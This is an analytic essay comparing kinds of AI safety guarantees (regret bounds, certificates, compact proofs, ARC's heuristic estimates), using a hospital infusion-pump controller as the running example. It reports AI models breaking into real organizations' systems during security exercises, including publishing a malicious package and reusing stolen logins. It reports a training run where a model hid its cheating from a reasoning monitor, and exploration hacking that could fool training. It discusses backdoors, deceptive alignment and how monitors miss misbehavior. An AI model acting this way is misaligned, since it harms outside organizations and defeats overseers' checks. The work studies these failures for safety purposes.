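In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. Contestants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

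So far, sampling has done better than ARC hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the main networks in Phase 1 were 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and that the most successful methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling." *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how one contestant started with an analytic estimator that tracked all covariances and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

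*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an informal survey that a participant wrote with the help of a language model, reports that one team's improved version of cumulant propagation cut the error at layer 32 by 77 percent compared with ARC's third-order version. The improved version's squared error was still about eight times that of running the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs.

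But the best samplers used information about the network's internals. Several skipped neurons that never became active in a trial run, and some calculated the first layer's effect exactly. One of the strongest documented entries also used an analytic estimate at layer 9 to correct its samples, which lowered its final error by 17.6 percent.

For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to help methods like cumulant propagation. If the conjectured formula is right, this reduces the third-order method's error by a factor of 512. In *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a Phase 2 contestant reports that a blend of three parts covariance propagation and one part sampling beat either method alone. These results show that a good mechanistic method is hard to find for deep networks, even random ones. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only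 that such a method exists.

### Rare outputs of trained models

ARC thinks of random networks as the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if researchers could update an explanation after each training step, they could in principle explain the trained network too. Nobody yet knows how to do this in general.

Earlier experiments on trained networks were less favorable to ARC's approach. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied language models with one to four layers. They compared two ways of estimating how often a model would produce a particular rare output:

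- *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that lead to the output and then corrects for having searched. Suppose the search finds that a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million, often triggers the output. If a tester runs 1,000 prompts containing the word and 100 give the output, prompts with that word contribute 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or one in ten million, to the total probability.
- *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and uses it to estimate how often the rare output would occur.

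Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best. Matolcsi considers this a negative result for ARC, since activation extrapolation was closer to ARC's ideas. However, if importance sampling's search misses the main trigger, its estimate will be far too low. The experiments used small models where the search succeeded often enough, so they provide little evidence about which method would work better on a model whose triggers are hard to find.

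Cumulant propagation alone isn't enough for trained models. It works on random networks because low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training can make particular high-order ones important. ARC is studying networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second set of weights is trained. In this setting, the explanation supplies information about the high-order terms, and the researchers believe an algorithm can learn that information during training. In 2025 they reported substantial progress but no complete solution, and described the setting as fairly narrow.

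Even tiny trained networks can be hard to understand. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center studied three AlgZoo networks closely, and they fully understand the smallest but not the largest.

### Are the explanations feasible to find?

The matching sampling principle could be true but useless if finding an explanation took vastly more computation than training the network. Christiano treats the bet that explanations can be found efficiently as separate from the bet that they exist, and much riskier. Mathematicians have mostly managed to explain by hand the patterns they found by hand. ARC hopes that gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors, can likewise find explanations for the complicated behavior it produces. Christiano puts the chance of this below one half.

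Matolcsi is much more pessimistic. In his example, ARC's method would eventually have to estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you." The model could reach that ending through an enormous number of unlikely stories, and he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what is on the internet.

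His deeper worry is about facts a model learned from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training texts did, and nothing inside the network explains why they did. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it explains nothing about alignment. Searching for a deeper reason behind every learned fact would be wasteful. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing any theory that connects the two, and an algorithm that tried to explain both might spend its time rediscovering the theory of gravity.

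In 2026 Christiano answered that ARC's plan had become clearer. The explanation should now account for everything a network computes, and assume only the simplest possible facts about the data, such as "Obama follows Barack". A search for simple facts would exclude "This model always behaves well", because that is about as complicated as the model itself. Details with no explanation no longer need to be included in π, because the estimator handles them by running longer, as it did with the 1,024 cases.

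This is a good answer for systems whose inputs someone can define mathematically, such as a chess program. For models trained on human writing, ARC still has to separate what a model has learned about the world from how it reasons, and Christiano acknowledges that real work remains on this.

### Triggers and weights that resist analysis

Some failures are so rare that even a correct estimate of their probability wouldn't help. Christiano's standard example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A tester can't produce these factors, although the model can easily check them. A random guess would be right with probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so the estimated risk is practically zero on any distribution the tester can sample from, and training has no effect on it.

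To remove this behavior, developers would have to train on a distribution they can describe but not sample from, such as "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048." ARC says its methods will eventually need to handle such distributions. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

Someone who chooses a network's weights may also be able to hide behavior in them, much as cryptographers can disguise a program so that reading its code gives practically no help in discovering what it hides. A short explanation of the hidden behavior exists, because whoever planted it could give one. But if the cryptographic assumptions behind the disguise hold, no efficient algorithm can find that explanation from the weights alone. ARC studied a formal version of this problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

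This is the main reason ARC wants to observe training. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating a network's behavior if it has access to the process that produced the weights. Gradient descent has to build any hidden mechanism step by step, and an explaining algorithm that follows each step might keep track of it. A company that receives only the finished weights from a supplier it doesn't trust couldn't follow those steps.

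Even an honest developer might not have it, because companies often build new products by further training a model from an earlier project. The explaining algorithm can't follow training that took place before the algorithm existed. Matolcsi recalls that ARC might have to ask such a company to train a new model from scratch.

Before the results on wide random networks, Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's ambitious plan would work at roughly zero. When Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, he gave it about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, and using those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He also thought that if the approach was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6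 to 12 months.

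## Which guarantees bear on which failures?

Suppose all four programs succeeded completely with the same AI system, a controller that sets the doses on a hospital's infusion pumps. It makes a million decisions, and each harmful one counts as a loss of 1. The hospital might then receive these guarantees:

- The controller's regret after T decisions is at most √T, which is 1,000 units of loss.
- No dose harms a patient as long as the world model is right, and the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step.
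- The controller chooses the right dose for at least 99.9 percent of inputs, averaged over a stated distribution, so it makes at most 1,000 errors on average.
- The best estimate of the probability of a harmful dose is one in a billion, which predicts 0.001 harmful doses.

The estimate looks a million times better than the regret bound, but the two figures measure different things.

Regret is measured against the best policy in the comparison class. If that policy harms a patient in 2 percent of a million decisions, and each harm counts as one loss, a controller with a regret bound of 1,000 can harm patients 21,000 times without violating the bound. The bound also doesn't restrict when the extra 1,000 losses occur.

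The chance that the certificate's world model holds throughout is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. The other 63 percent is an upper limit on the risk of harm. The actual risk may be far lower because many errors in the model would not affect any patient, but a single error could make every later dose unsafe.

The accuracy bound measures errors in absolute terms, not relative to a comparison policy. It doesn't account for how serious the errors are or which patients they affect, and it holds only if the million decisions come from the distribution assumed in the theorem.

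The estimate leaves out the chance that the explanation missed something, which no existing method can calculate. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an overlooked mechanism that raises the true rate to one in a thousand. The expected number of harmful doses is then about 10, which is 10,000 times the original prediction, and almost all of it comes from the mechanism that may have been overlooked.

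A guarantee can relate to a failure mode in four ways. It *excludes* the failure if the failure would make the guaranteed statement false while the assumptions hold. It *limits* the failure if it bounds or estimates how often the failure happens or how much damage it does. It *assumes the failure away* if the guarantee is useful only if the failure doesn't happen. It *does not cover* the failure if the failure could happen without affecting either the statement or its assumptions.

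### Wrong specifications

All four guarantees take some definition of success as given. For a regret bound it is a reward, for a certificate a safety specification, for a compact proof a score, and for ARC's estimate a catastrophe detector. If the definition overlooks lethal combinations of permitted doses, all four guarantees can hold while the controller prescribes such a combination. Kosoy's regret under the user's own goals is a partial exception because it limits the damage from a badly stated goal, but it assumes that the user's answers or behavior reveal the right one.

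Small errors in a specification can become large ones when a system optimizes for it. "The patient's blood pressure stays in the normal range" is a reasonable stand-in for health when doctors write the prescriptions, but a system that searches for the best score may find drugs that keep the reading normal while the patient gets worse. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They require every specification to have a maximum, so that a system can satisfy it completely and gains nothing by optimizing further. This reduces the problem, but the system may still reach the maximum in a harmful way.

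Writing a better specification takes communication between people, and between people and AI systems. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a lower bound on how much. In the model, N agents, some of them human, have to agree on M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect nearly the same value for each objective, to within ε. They are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, and no message gets lost or garbled. Even so, there are objectives and starting beliefs for which every possible method needs a number of bits that grows at least like

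M · N² · log(1/ε).

If we set the unspecified constant to 1, two agents with ten objectives and an ε of 0.01 need about 270 bits, which is less than a text message. A hundred agents with a thousand objectives need about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. The general bound is manageable at these sizes, but it becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is exponentially large, for instance if every state of a complicated task has its own objective. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable depends on human values amounting to exponentially many objectives.

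A second bound requires much more communication but covers fewer methods. It applies when the agents first work out a shared set of starting beliefs in a particular way and each bit of a message can shift the probabilities only by a limited factor. The log(1/ε) in the formula then becomes Dν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. With a million states and a ν of 0.1, the two agents with ten objectives need about four million bits instead of 270. Most of those bits are due to the difference in beliefs. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents with the same starting beliefs can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on the number of states.

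Both bounds are worst-case results, so they show that some sets of objectives are this hard to agree on, but not whether human values are among them. The agents could also all agree on the same wrong value. It is still sensible to agree on a short list of objectives and concentrate on the situations where failures would do the most damage, as Nayebi advises. This favors narrow specifications, such as a ban on lethal doses, over trying to write down everything a hospital wants.

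### Wrong models of the world

A regret bound limits failures caused by an unknown environment, as long as one of the learner's hypotheses is true, because the learner must do well in every environment those hypotheses allow. A certificate holds only if the world model is accurate to within the certificate's allowance for error. A compact proof does not address this kind of failure, because it describes a network's answers and would still hold if every drug in the hospital were mislabeled. ARC's estimate is a prediction of what the catastrophe detector will return, so relying on it means assuming that the detector judges the effects of outputs correctly.

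Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows how an ordinary mistake can falsify a world model. In four incidents, the company's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, an online library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

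There was no certificate for these exercises. Suppose someone had proved that nothing the model did could affect a machine outside the exercise. The proof would have relied on a world model in which the exercise was isolated from the internet. Because the connection was actually open, the proof would not have guaranteed anything about the real exercises, even if its reasoning was flawless.

The allowance for model error would have been little help. With a risk of one in a million per step, a run of 1,000 steps has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no error. That calculation treats errors as equally possible at every step, but this one was present from the start and lasted the whole run, which took about 10 to 34 hours. The runs also shared the mistake, because the same outside company had built all the exercises. A low error rate per step would therefore have been misleading, and a useful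 rate would have had to count how many exercises were set up wrongly.

It also took a long time for anyone to notice. Anthropic's first report, in July 2026, covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. That search had missed some transcripts, and the company didn't discover the fourth incident, from January, until August. Yet this assumption was unusually easy to check, because a program inside the exercise could have tried to reach a public website before each run. A model of how a drug affects patients with a rare disease is much harder to check.

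One of the models, an internal research model, spent a significant part of its run testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet. Anthropic considers the model's reading of the evidence biased. But a perfect replica would look exactly like the real internet, so no evidence could have ruled it out. A regret bound that relies on learning the truth can't help when two possibilities look the same. Infra-Bayesian worst-case planning would have helped, because an agent that kept both possibilities in one hypothesis would have acted as if the internet were real.

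### Irreversible mistakes

As the choice between two unlabeled drugs showed, no learner can have a useful regret bound if it can discover a trap only by falling into it. Ordinary bounds assume there are no traps, and delegative ones rely on an adviser who avoids them. A bound that does hold in a world with traps limits the probability of early disasters more tightly than late ones. Suppose a fatal software error makes every later decision count as a loss of 1, and the best policy loses nothing. Such an error in the first half of the million decisions adds at least 500,000 to regret. If expected regret is at most 1,000, the probability of an error that early is at most 0.2 percent. The same bound allows an error that is certain to happen in the last 1,000 decisions.

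One of the main strengths of a certificate is that it can rule out irreversible mistakes, relative to its world model. The specification can forbid every state from which no safe action remains, as in the example of the car that can always stop, so the system doesn't have to discover those states by trial and error. However, this only works for dangers that the world model already includes.

A compact proof of average accuracy does not address irreversible harm. It treats each answer separately, and a fatal dose counts the same as one that is slightly too low unless the score is designed to distinguish them. ARC's estimate limits irreversible harm if a single output can cause it. If the harm comes from a hundred outputs that each look harmless, the detector has to examine all of them together, and the estimator has to work out a much more complicated probability.

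### Changed conditions and rare inputs

For a guarantee about an average, one can calculate how much change in the inputs it tolerates. If no input becomes more than w times as common as before, then

new failure rate ≤ w × old failure rate,

because each failing input contributes at most w times as much as it used to. For the controller with 99.9 percent accuracy, a w of 10 allows 10,000 errors in a million decisions instead of 1,000, and a w of 1,000 leaves no guarantee at all. If a failure rate of one in a billion is correct, even a w of a million raises it only to one in a thousand. This is a good reason to want extremely low probabilities, even for a system that makes only a few thousand decisions. But the formula does nothing for inputs that never occurred before, such as prescriptions for a drug that came on the market last week.

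The proofs about the network that finds the largest of four numbers hold up better under a change in the mix of inputs than their average accuracy guarantees suggest, because the network stays correct on the inputs they certify, however common those inputs become.

Some regret bounds hold for every sequence of events, but they can still allow many errors when conditions change, because the comparison policy may also do badly. Suppose one adviser is always right for the first 500,000 decisions and always wrong for the next 500,000, while a second adviser is the reverse. Each is wrong 500,000 times, so a learner with a regret of at most 1,000 may be wrong 501,000 times, although switching advisers at the right moment would have avoided every error. A better guarantee requires a comparison class that includes policies that switch.

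A certificate covers exactly the changes its world model allows for. For example, a model that allows any level of kidney function, from normal to zero, remains valid if the hospital opens a kidney ward. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will change, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. This favors conservative models and short approval periods.

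Regret bounds help least with rare catastrophic inputs. A bound of 1,000 units of loss still allows a catastrophe that counts as one unit. Counting the catastrophe as 10,000 units doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because bounds like the one for exponential weights grow in proportion to the largest possible loss, so the bound would become 10 million. Compact proofs rule out errors on the inputs they certify but don't show which of the other inputs fail. A world-model certificate can rule out the failure if its verifier reasons about every input. ARC's method is meant to estimate such risks, although its successes so far are with networks whose weights are random.

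Nayebi also proves a result about rare states, for agents with limited computing power who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. In some cases, agents whose beliefs differ by ν need at least about 1/ν samples before they can send their first useful message, so discovering a disagreement about a one-in-a-billion danger may take a billion samples. Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable," meaning that in a large enough world, some states will always remain where a system can earn a high score without doing what people want. This conclusion is too broad to apply to all four programs, because the proof covers a family of sampling methods. It doesn't cover a verifier that proves something about all inputs at once or an estimator that deduces its answer from the weights.

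### Different systems and planted backdoors

Every guarantee describes a mathematical object, so it applies to the physical machine a hospital runs only if the two match. For a regret bound, the machine must carry out the algorithm in the theorem, and for a compact proof or heuristic explanation, it must use the same weights as the model analyzed. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two weight files can largely settle whether the weights match, but they are only one part of a deployed system. For example, the Claude models in the security exercises ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released products, so a guarantee for the product would not have applied to the tests, even if the weights were identical.

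When the weights do change, compact proofs have an advantage, because one like the cubic proof can be rerun in a fraction of a second, while an explanation that depends on observing training is much harder for an outsider to reproduce.

Certificates can cover more of the machine, because the world model may include the hardware and the other software, but the model still leaves out detail below some level. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers compromised through the physical properties of the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. This is impossible in a model where memory cells change only when a program writes to them. The framework's proposed remedy is to build up from simple devices with proofs based on physics, including a way to reveal tampering.

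The guarantees differ more sharply on planted backdoors. A certificate that checks outputs blocks a backdoor's forbidden effects without finding the backdoor. If no lethal dose can pass the verifier, the trigger doesn't matter. A proof that a network is right on all inputs would also rule out a backdoor, but a proof of 99.9 percent average accuracy would not rule out one whose trigger is rare enough to fall within the remaining 0.1 percent. ARC's method might find the mechanism if the explaining algorithm had observed the training, but cryptographic obfuscation could defeat a search that starts from the finished weights. Regret bounds assume there is no backdoor, since they describe a known algorithm and a backdoor would replace part of it.

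### Deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is the hardest case because the model's behavior depends on whether it is being assessed. Any test must differ from real use in some way, and the model may notice the difference. Anthropic met a mild version of this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

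The company found no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents were not cases of deceptive alignment. But its alignment checks before release had not predicted misbehavior this severe. Stronger evidence about a deceptive model would have to come from limiting the harm it can do, checking what it produces, or analyzing its weights.

A regret bound that covers the whole period of use limits the harm a model can do after it stops cooperating, because all of that harm counts towards the total. Suppose the controller chooses perfect doses for 900,000 decisions and then harms a patient every time, adding 100,000 units of regret. If expected regret is at most 1,000, the probability of this happening is at most 1 percent.

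But a deceptive model could behave well for a long time before causing harm, and a regret bound that grows with time permits this. Suppose regret never exceeds √T after T decisions. A controller that has made no errors in a million decisions can then harm about 1,000 patients in a row before it violates the bound. After 100 million decisions without an error, it can harm about 10,000. The longer the controller behaves well, the more damage the bound allows it to do at once, when its users trust it most. A bound that stopped growing would be better, but even a fixed allowance of six errors is too many if one of them could disable the people or systems that would respond.

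The bound also has to hold for the model in question. A deceptively aligned network would violate a tight bound, so proving the bound requires showing that training doesn't produce such a network. Byrnes objected that this is the original problem in another form, and researchers have not yet proved anything about regret that answers his objection for neural networks.

Checking each output doesn't require knowing what the model is trying to do. For the infusion pumps, a verifier might calculate the highest safe dose for each patient and block anything above it. Even if a deceptive controller behaved differently after the tests, no patient would get more than that dose.

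The controller could look for errors in the world model. If those errors make the verifier accept one unsafe plan in every million plans, and the controller examines a million plans at random, it has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that the verifier wrongly considers safe. Unless the world model is right about all of those plans, the verifier needs a limit on how many the controller can try.

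The controller could also do harm without violating its specification. A specification that only forbids overdoses permits the controller to choose the least effective dose for every patient, and a million slightly bad doses might do more damage than a single lethal dose. To rule this out, the specification would have to require treatment to be good as well as safe, and good treatment is much harder to specify.

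The Claude incidents offer some evidence about what a check should look at. Anthropic ran several kinds of monitor on the transcripts, all of them AI systems that look for dangerous behavior without proving anything. One that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated and nothing real was being harmed. Classifiers that screen for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents the company examined in depth, and classifiers that block dangerous actions by coding agents would have blocked two. Three incidents are a small sample, but the result makes sense, because a check that accepts the model's own account of its situation can be no more reliable than that account. The same applies to a verifier that takes part of its world model from the system under test.

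Analyzing the weights could in principle reveal a deceptive mechanism before the model used it. A compact proof that covered every input would rule out the failure. A proof about an average is much weaker, but it can still help. If a tenth of the distribution consists of inputs exactly like those in real use, a proof of 99.9 percent accuracy limits the error rate on those inputs to 1 percent, which rules out a model that always misbehaves in real use. But real use is hard to describe mathematically. If the model would misbehave only once the year is 2032, and no input in the distribution mentions 2032, the proof doesn't rule that out. And for large networks, compounding errors make today's bounds too loose to prove anything.

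ARC hopes to do better by estimating the probability of misbehavior and training the model to reduce it. A training run at Google shows how training against a sign of misbehavior can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61 percent less common in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

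If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of cheating, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, 89 were mentioned in its reasoning and 11 were not. By the end it took 126, of which 80 were mentioned and 46 were not. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen an improvement, although unmentioned cheating had quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model still mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

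This matters for reports of progress too. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news if the measurements would also catch cheating that isn't mentioned in the models' output.

ARC's estimate is less exposed to this problem than written reasoning is. A model can change what it writes about its behavior without changing the behavior, but a mechanistic estimate comes from the weights that produce the behavior. If the explanation covers every mechanism that could cause a catastrophe, the estimate falls only when the risk does. If the explanation is incomplete, training can also lower the estimate by replacing a mechanism that the explanation covers with one that it misses, and nothing in the training would penalize the replacement.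 Building the explanation alongside training is partly meant to prevent this.

Google could see what had gone wrong because it could count shortcuts in the solutions, independently of what the model wrote. No such count is possible for a catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion, so there would be no independent way to check the estimate. ARC could test its method on failures common enough to measure, but would then have to assume that it works equally well on rare ones.

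A more direct use of the weights would be to find out what a model believes. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that forbids an AI system to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful, and note that verifying this requires a reliable way of extracting beliefs. The Mythos 5 case shows that such a method is still far off. Anthropic had the weights, the full transcript and plenty of time, but could not establish whether the model believed its repeated statements that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make a simulation less plausible, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw single pieces of the evidence, without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to recognize a real system. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its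 answer. An analysis of its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements didn't match its internal state.

For a narrow task such as setting doses, checking outputs is the best of these defenses, and the only one that engineers could build today. Checking outputs offers much less for a general assistant, because nobody can specify which of the assistant's answers are safe. Analyzing the weights is the approach that might eventually work there, but it is also the furthest from working on a large model.

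The table shows what each guarantee could do about each failure, assuming the guarantee has been established for the system in question. Nobody has established any of these guarantees for a large general-purpose model.

| Failure | Regret bound | Certificate | Compact proof | Heuristic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Assumes it away; limits it if the agent learns the user's goal | Assumes it away | Assumes it away | Assumes it away |
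| Wrong model of the world | Limits it if one of the hypotheses is true | Assumes it away, with an allowance for error | Silent | Assumes that the detector judges effects correctly |
| Irreversible mistakes | Usually assumes them away; limits them with a safe adviser | Excludes those in the model | Silent | Limits those that the detector recognizes |
| Distribution shift | Limits losses relative to the comparison policy | Excludes harm from changes that the model allows | Limits errors if the shift is mild | Limits failures under larger shifts if the estimate is right |
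| Rare catastrophic inputs | Silent, unless one failure would exceed the whole bound | Excludes them if the verifier covers every input | Excludes errors only on certified inputs | Limits them, subject to revision |
| Mismatch between analyzed and deployed system | Assumes it away | Excludes harm only from parts and faults in the model | Assumes it away, but is cheap to recheck | Assumes it away |
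| Planted backdoor | Assumes it away | Excludes the effects that the specification forbids | Excludes it if the proof covers every input; otherwise silent | Limits it if the explanation finds the mechanism |
| Deceptive alignment | Limits total harm, but allows a late burst | Excludes the effects that the specification forbids | Excludes it if the proof covers every input; otherwise limits it only on inputs in the distribution | Limits it if the explanation finds the mechanism |

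## Can one kind of guarantee supply what another lacks?

The four guarantees have different weaknesses, and a developer can cover some of the gaps in one with parts of another. Each combination still depends on an assumption that neither program can prove.

### Unknown probabilities in a world model

A certificate needs a true world model, but nobody can supply exact probabilities for much of the world. Ammann's thesis therefore calls for a framework that covers both Bayesian uncertainty, where every possibility has a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, where no single probability is known. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses and the world models of Dalrymple and colleagues already cover both, because they use sets of probability distributions.

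Engineers have long used a simple version, the interval Markov decision process, in which the probability of each step lies within a stated range. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, give the example of a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the robot arrives in two moves with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. A certificate can guarantee a probability of at least 0.36 even if nobody knows the exact probability of each move. For larger models, according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), existing programs such as PRISM and Storm can efficiently find the policy with the best worst-case performance. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds cover learning in models of this kind.

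Building a large model out of smaller ones is harder. Suppose that if it rains tomorrow, a firm will gain 10 if a fair coin lands heads and lose 10 if it lands tails. Nobody knows the chance of rain, but the expected gain is exactly 0 because that chance is the same after heads and after tails. The standard way of combining sets of distributions doesn't require the two chances to be equal. It allows for certain rain after heads and none after tails, or the reverse, so the expected gain could be anywhere from −5 to 5.

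Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, solve this by giving each unknown a name, so that two parts of a model can refer to the same one. They prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than the standard ones. They cite infra-Bayesianism and thank Kosoy, Appel and Dalrymple for discussions at ARIA's workshops. ARIA helped fund both this theory and the programming language they then built on it.

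The language is a library of about 1,200 lines that handles only discrete models. To get exact bounds, it has to try every combination of extreme values, about a trillion for 40 unknowns. A faster method needs only one pass and is still sound, but in the rain example it would again give bounds of −5 to 5. The language also updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, without the offsets that keep an infra-Bayesian agent to its original plan. Omitting them doesn't matter for certifying a policy fixed in advance, but it could matter for an agent that replans as it learns.

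Learning the right ranges from experience is a separate problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a polynomial-time learner whose regret grows roughly like √T for one class of imprecise hypotheses, and proves that the problem is NP-hard for several slightly broader classes. The regret bound still requires one of the learner's hypotheses to be true.

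A simpler version of their algorithm shows why a verifier can't just reuse what such a learner has learned. For each action, the algorithm keeps a set of average outcomes that it treats as possible. The set starts small and grows only when an observed average falls outside it, so the learner is optimistic and ignores bad outcomes until it sees them. This limits regret because the learner's model improves each time the set grows. But a verifier has to err on the side of including too many possibilities.

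Suppose the robot's moves have succeeded 80 percent of the time for years. A learner can act as if the probability of success were always 0.8 and adjust if it falls. A certificate for next year has to cover a range of probabilities that includes 0.6, unless someone can explain why the probability won't fall that far. Past data can show that the range is too narrow but not that it is wide enough, so the certificate still depends on the assumption that the true probabilities will stay inside it.

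### An estimate in place of a bound

The plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, or the states of the world that result from them. The function may be far too slow to run in practice, but someone has to define it. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* calls this function "something to align to" and describes defining it as the most neglected part of the agenda. One difficulty is that the score has to reward making the world better, not just persuading the user that it is.

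In a narrow domain, a world model and a specification could supply the function h that ARC's method needs. For each output y, the world model predicts what would happen and the specification determines which results count as harm, which together give a probability of harm h(y). ARC's method would then estimate the average of h(M(x)) over inputs x, where M is the network.

For a network that controls a power grid, the world model could also describe the inputs, such as demand and weather. ARC otherwise plans to learn what inputs look like from samples. It reasons that training may have shaped a model to fool people, but nothing has shaped nature to do so. This argument is good for inputs like weather but weak for inputs from hostile users, who choose them to cause trouble.

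In return, ARC's method could provide a certificate with a much closer estimate of the probability of failure, because it doesn't assume that small errors all add up in the worst way.

But the specifications Ammann has in mind require an *upper bound* on the probability of harm. A sound bound is never too low if its assumptions hold, though it may be too high. An estimate can be too high or too low, and discovering a new mechanism may raise it a thousandfold.

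Adding a safety margin gives limited protection when a developer uses the estimates to choose which model to release. Suppose ARC finds an estimator whose root-mean-square error over training runs is one in a million. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error is at least ten times that large in at most 1 percent of runs. Adding ten in a million to the estimate therefore gives a valid upper limit for at least 99 percent of the models a developer might train. But if 1 percent of models have estimates that are much too low, a developer who trains 100 models has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one of them. If the developer releases the model with the lowest estimate, it is then likely to be one of those. Training a model to lower its own estimate could select for such errors even more strongly.

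Users of such a certificate would have to accept that its issuer might withdraw it even if nobody had made a mistake, and that the reason for withdrawing it might be discovered only after an accident. They would therefore need a way to stop the system safely at short notice. Nobody could say in advance how likely a withdrawal was.

A proof that covers most inputs would limit how much depends on the estimate. Suppose a proof shows that the grid controller never causes a blackout in 99.9 percent of expected conditions, and the estimated risk in the remaining conditions is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million. Even if the estimate is completely wrong, the risk is at most one in a thousand, provided the world model is right. This seems a more sensible use of heuristic estimates than replacing proofs with them altogether.

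### Debate inside a safety case

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. It can combine theorems with experiments and expert judgment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines one for a hypothetical system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research. The system works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, then returns a research paper. The developers then reset the data center.

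The developers train the system through debate. One AI debater defends an answer by dividing it into smaller claims, and another challenges it. They pursue only one branch of the argument, until it reaches a question simple enough for a human, or a model of human judgment, to decide. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
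2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with that error rate.

Buhl and colleagues call this an asymptotic guarantee, because it argues from very good performance in training to approximate alignment. An advantage is that developers only have to show that the model isn't giving up substantial reward, without defining scheming or detecting it directly.

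That is also the biggest gap in the argument. A model might avoid trying a winning strategy so that training can't reinforce it (exploration hacking), and training would then appear to have finished when it hadn't. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. One of their suggestions is to use ARC's heuristic explanations to predict whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because the model failed to explore. That prediction would be a defeasible estimate, so the first claim would be open to revision too.

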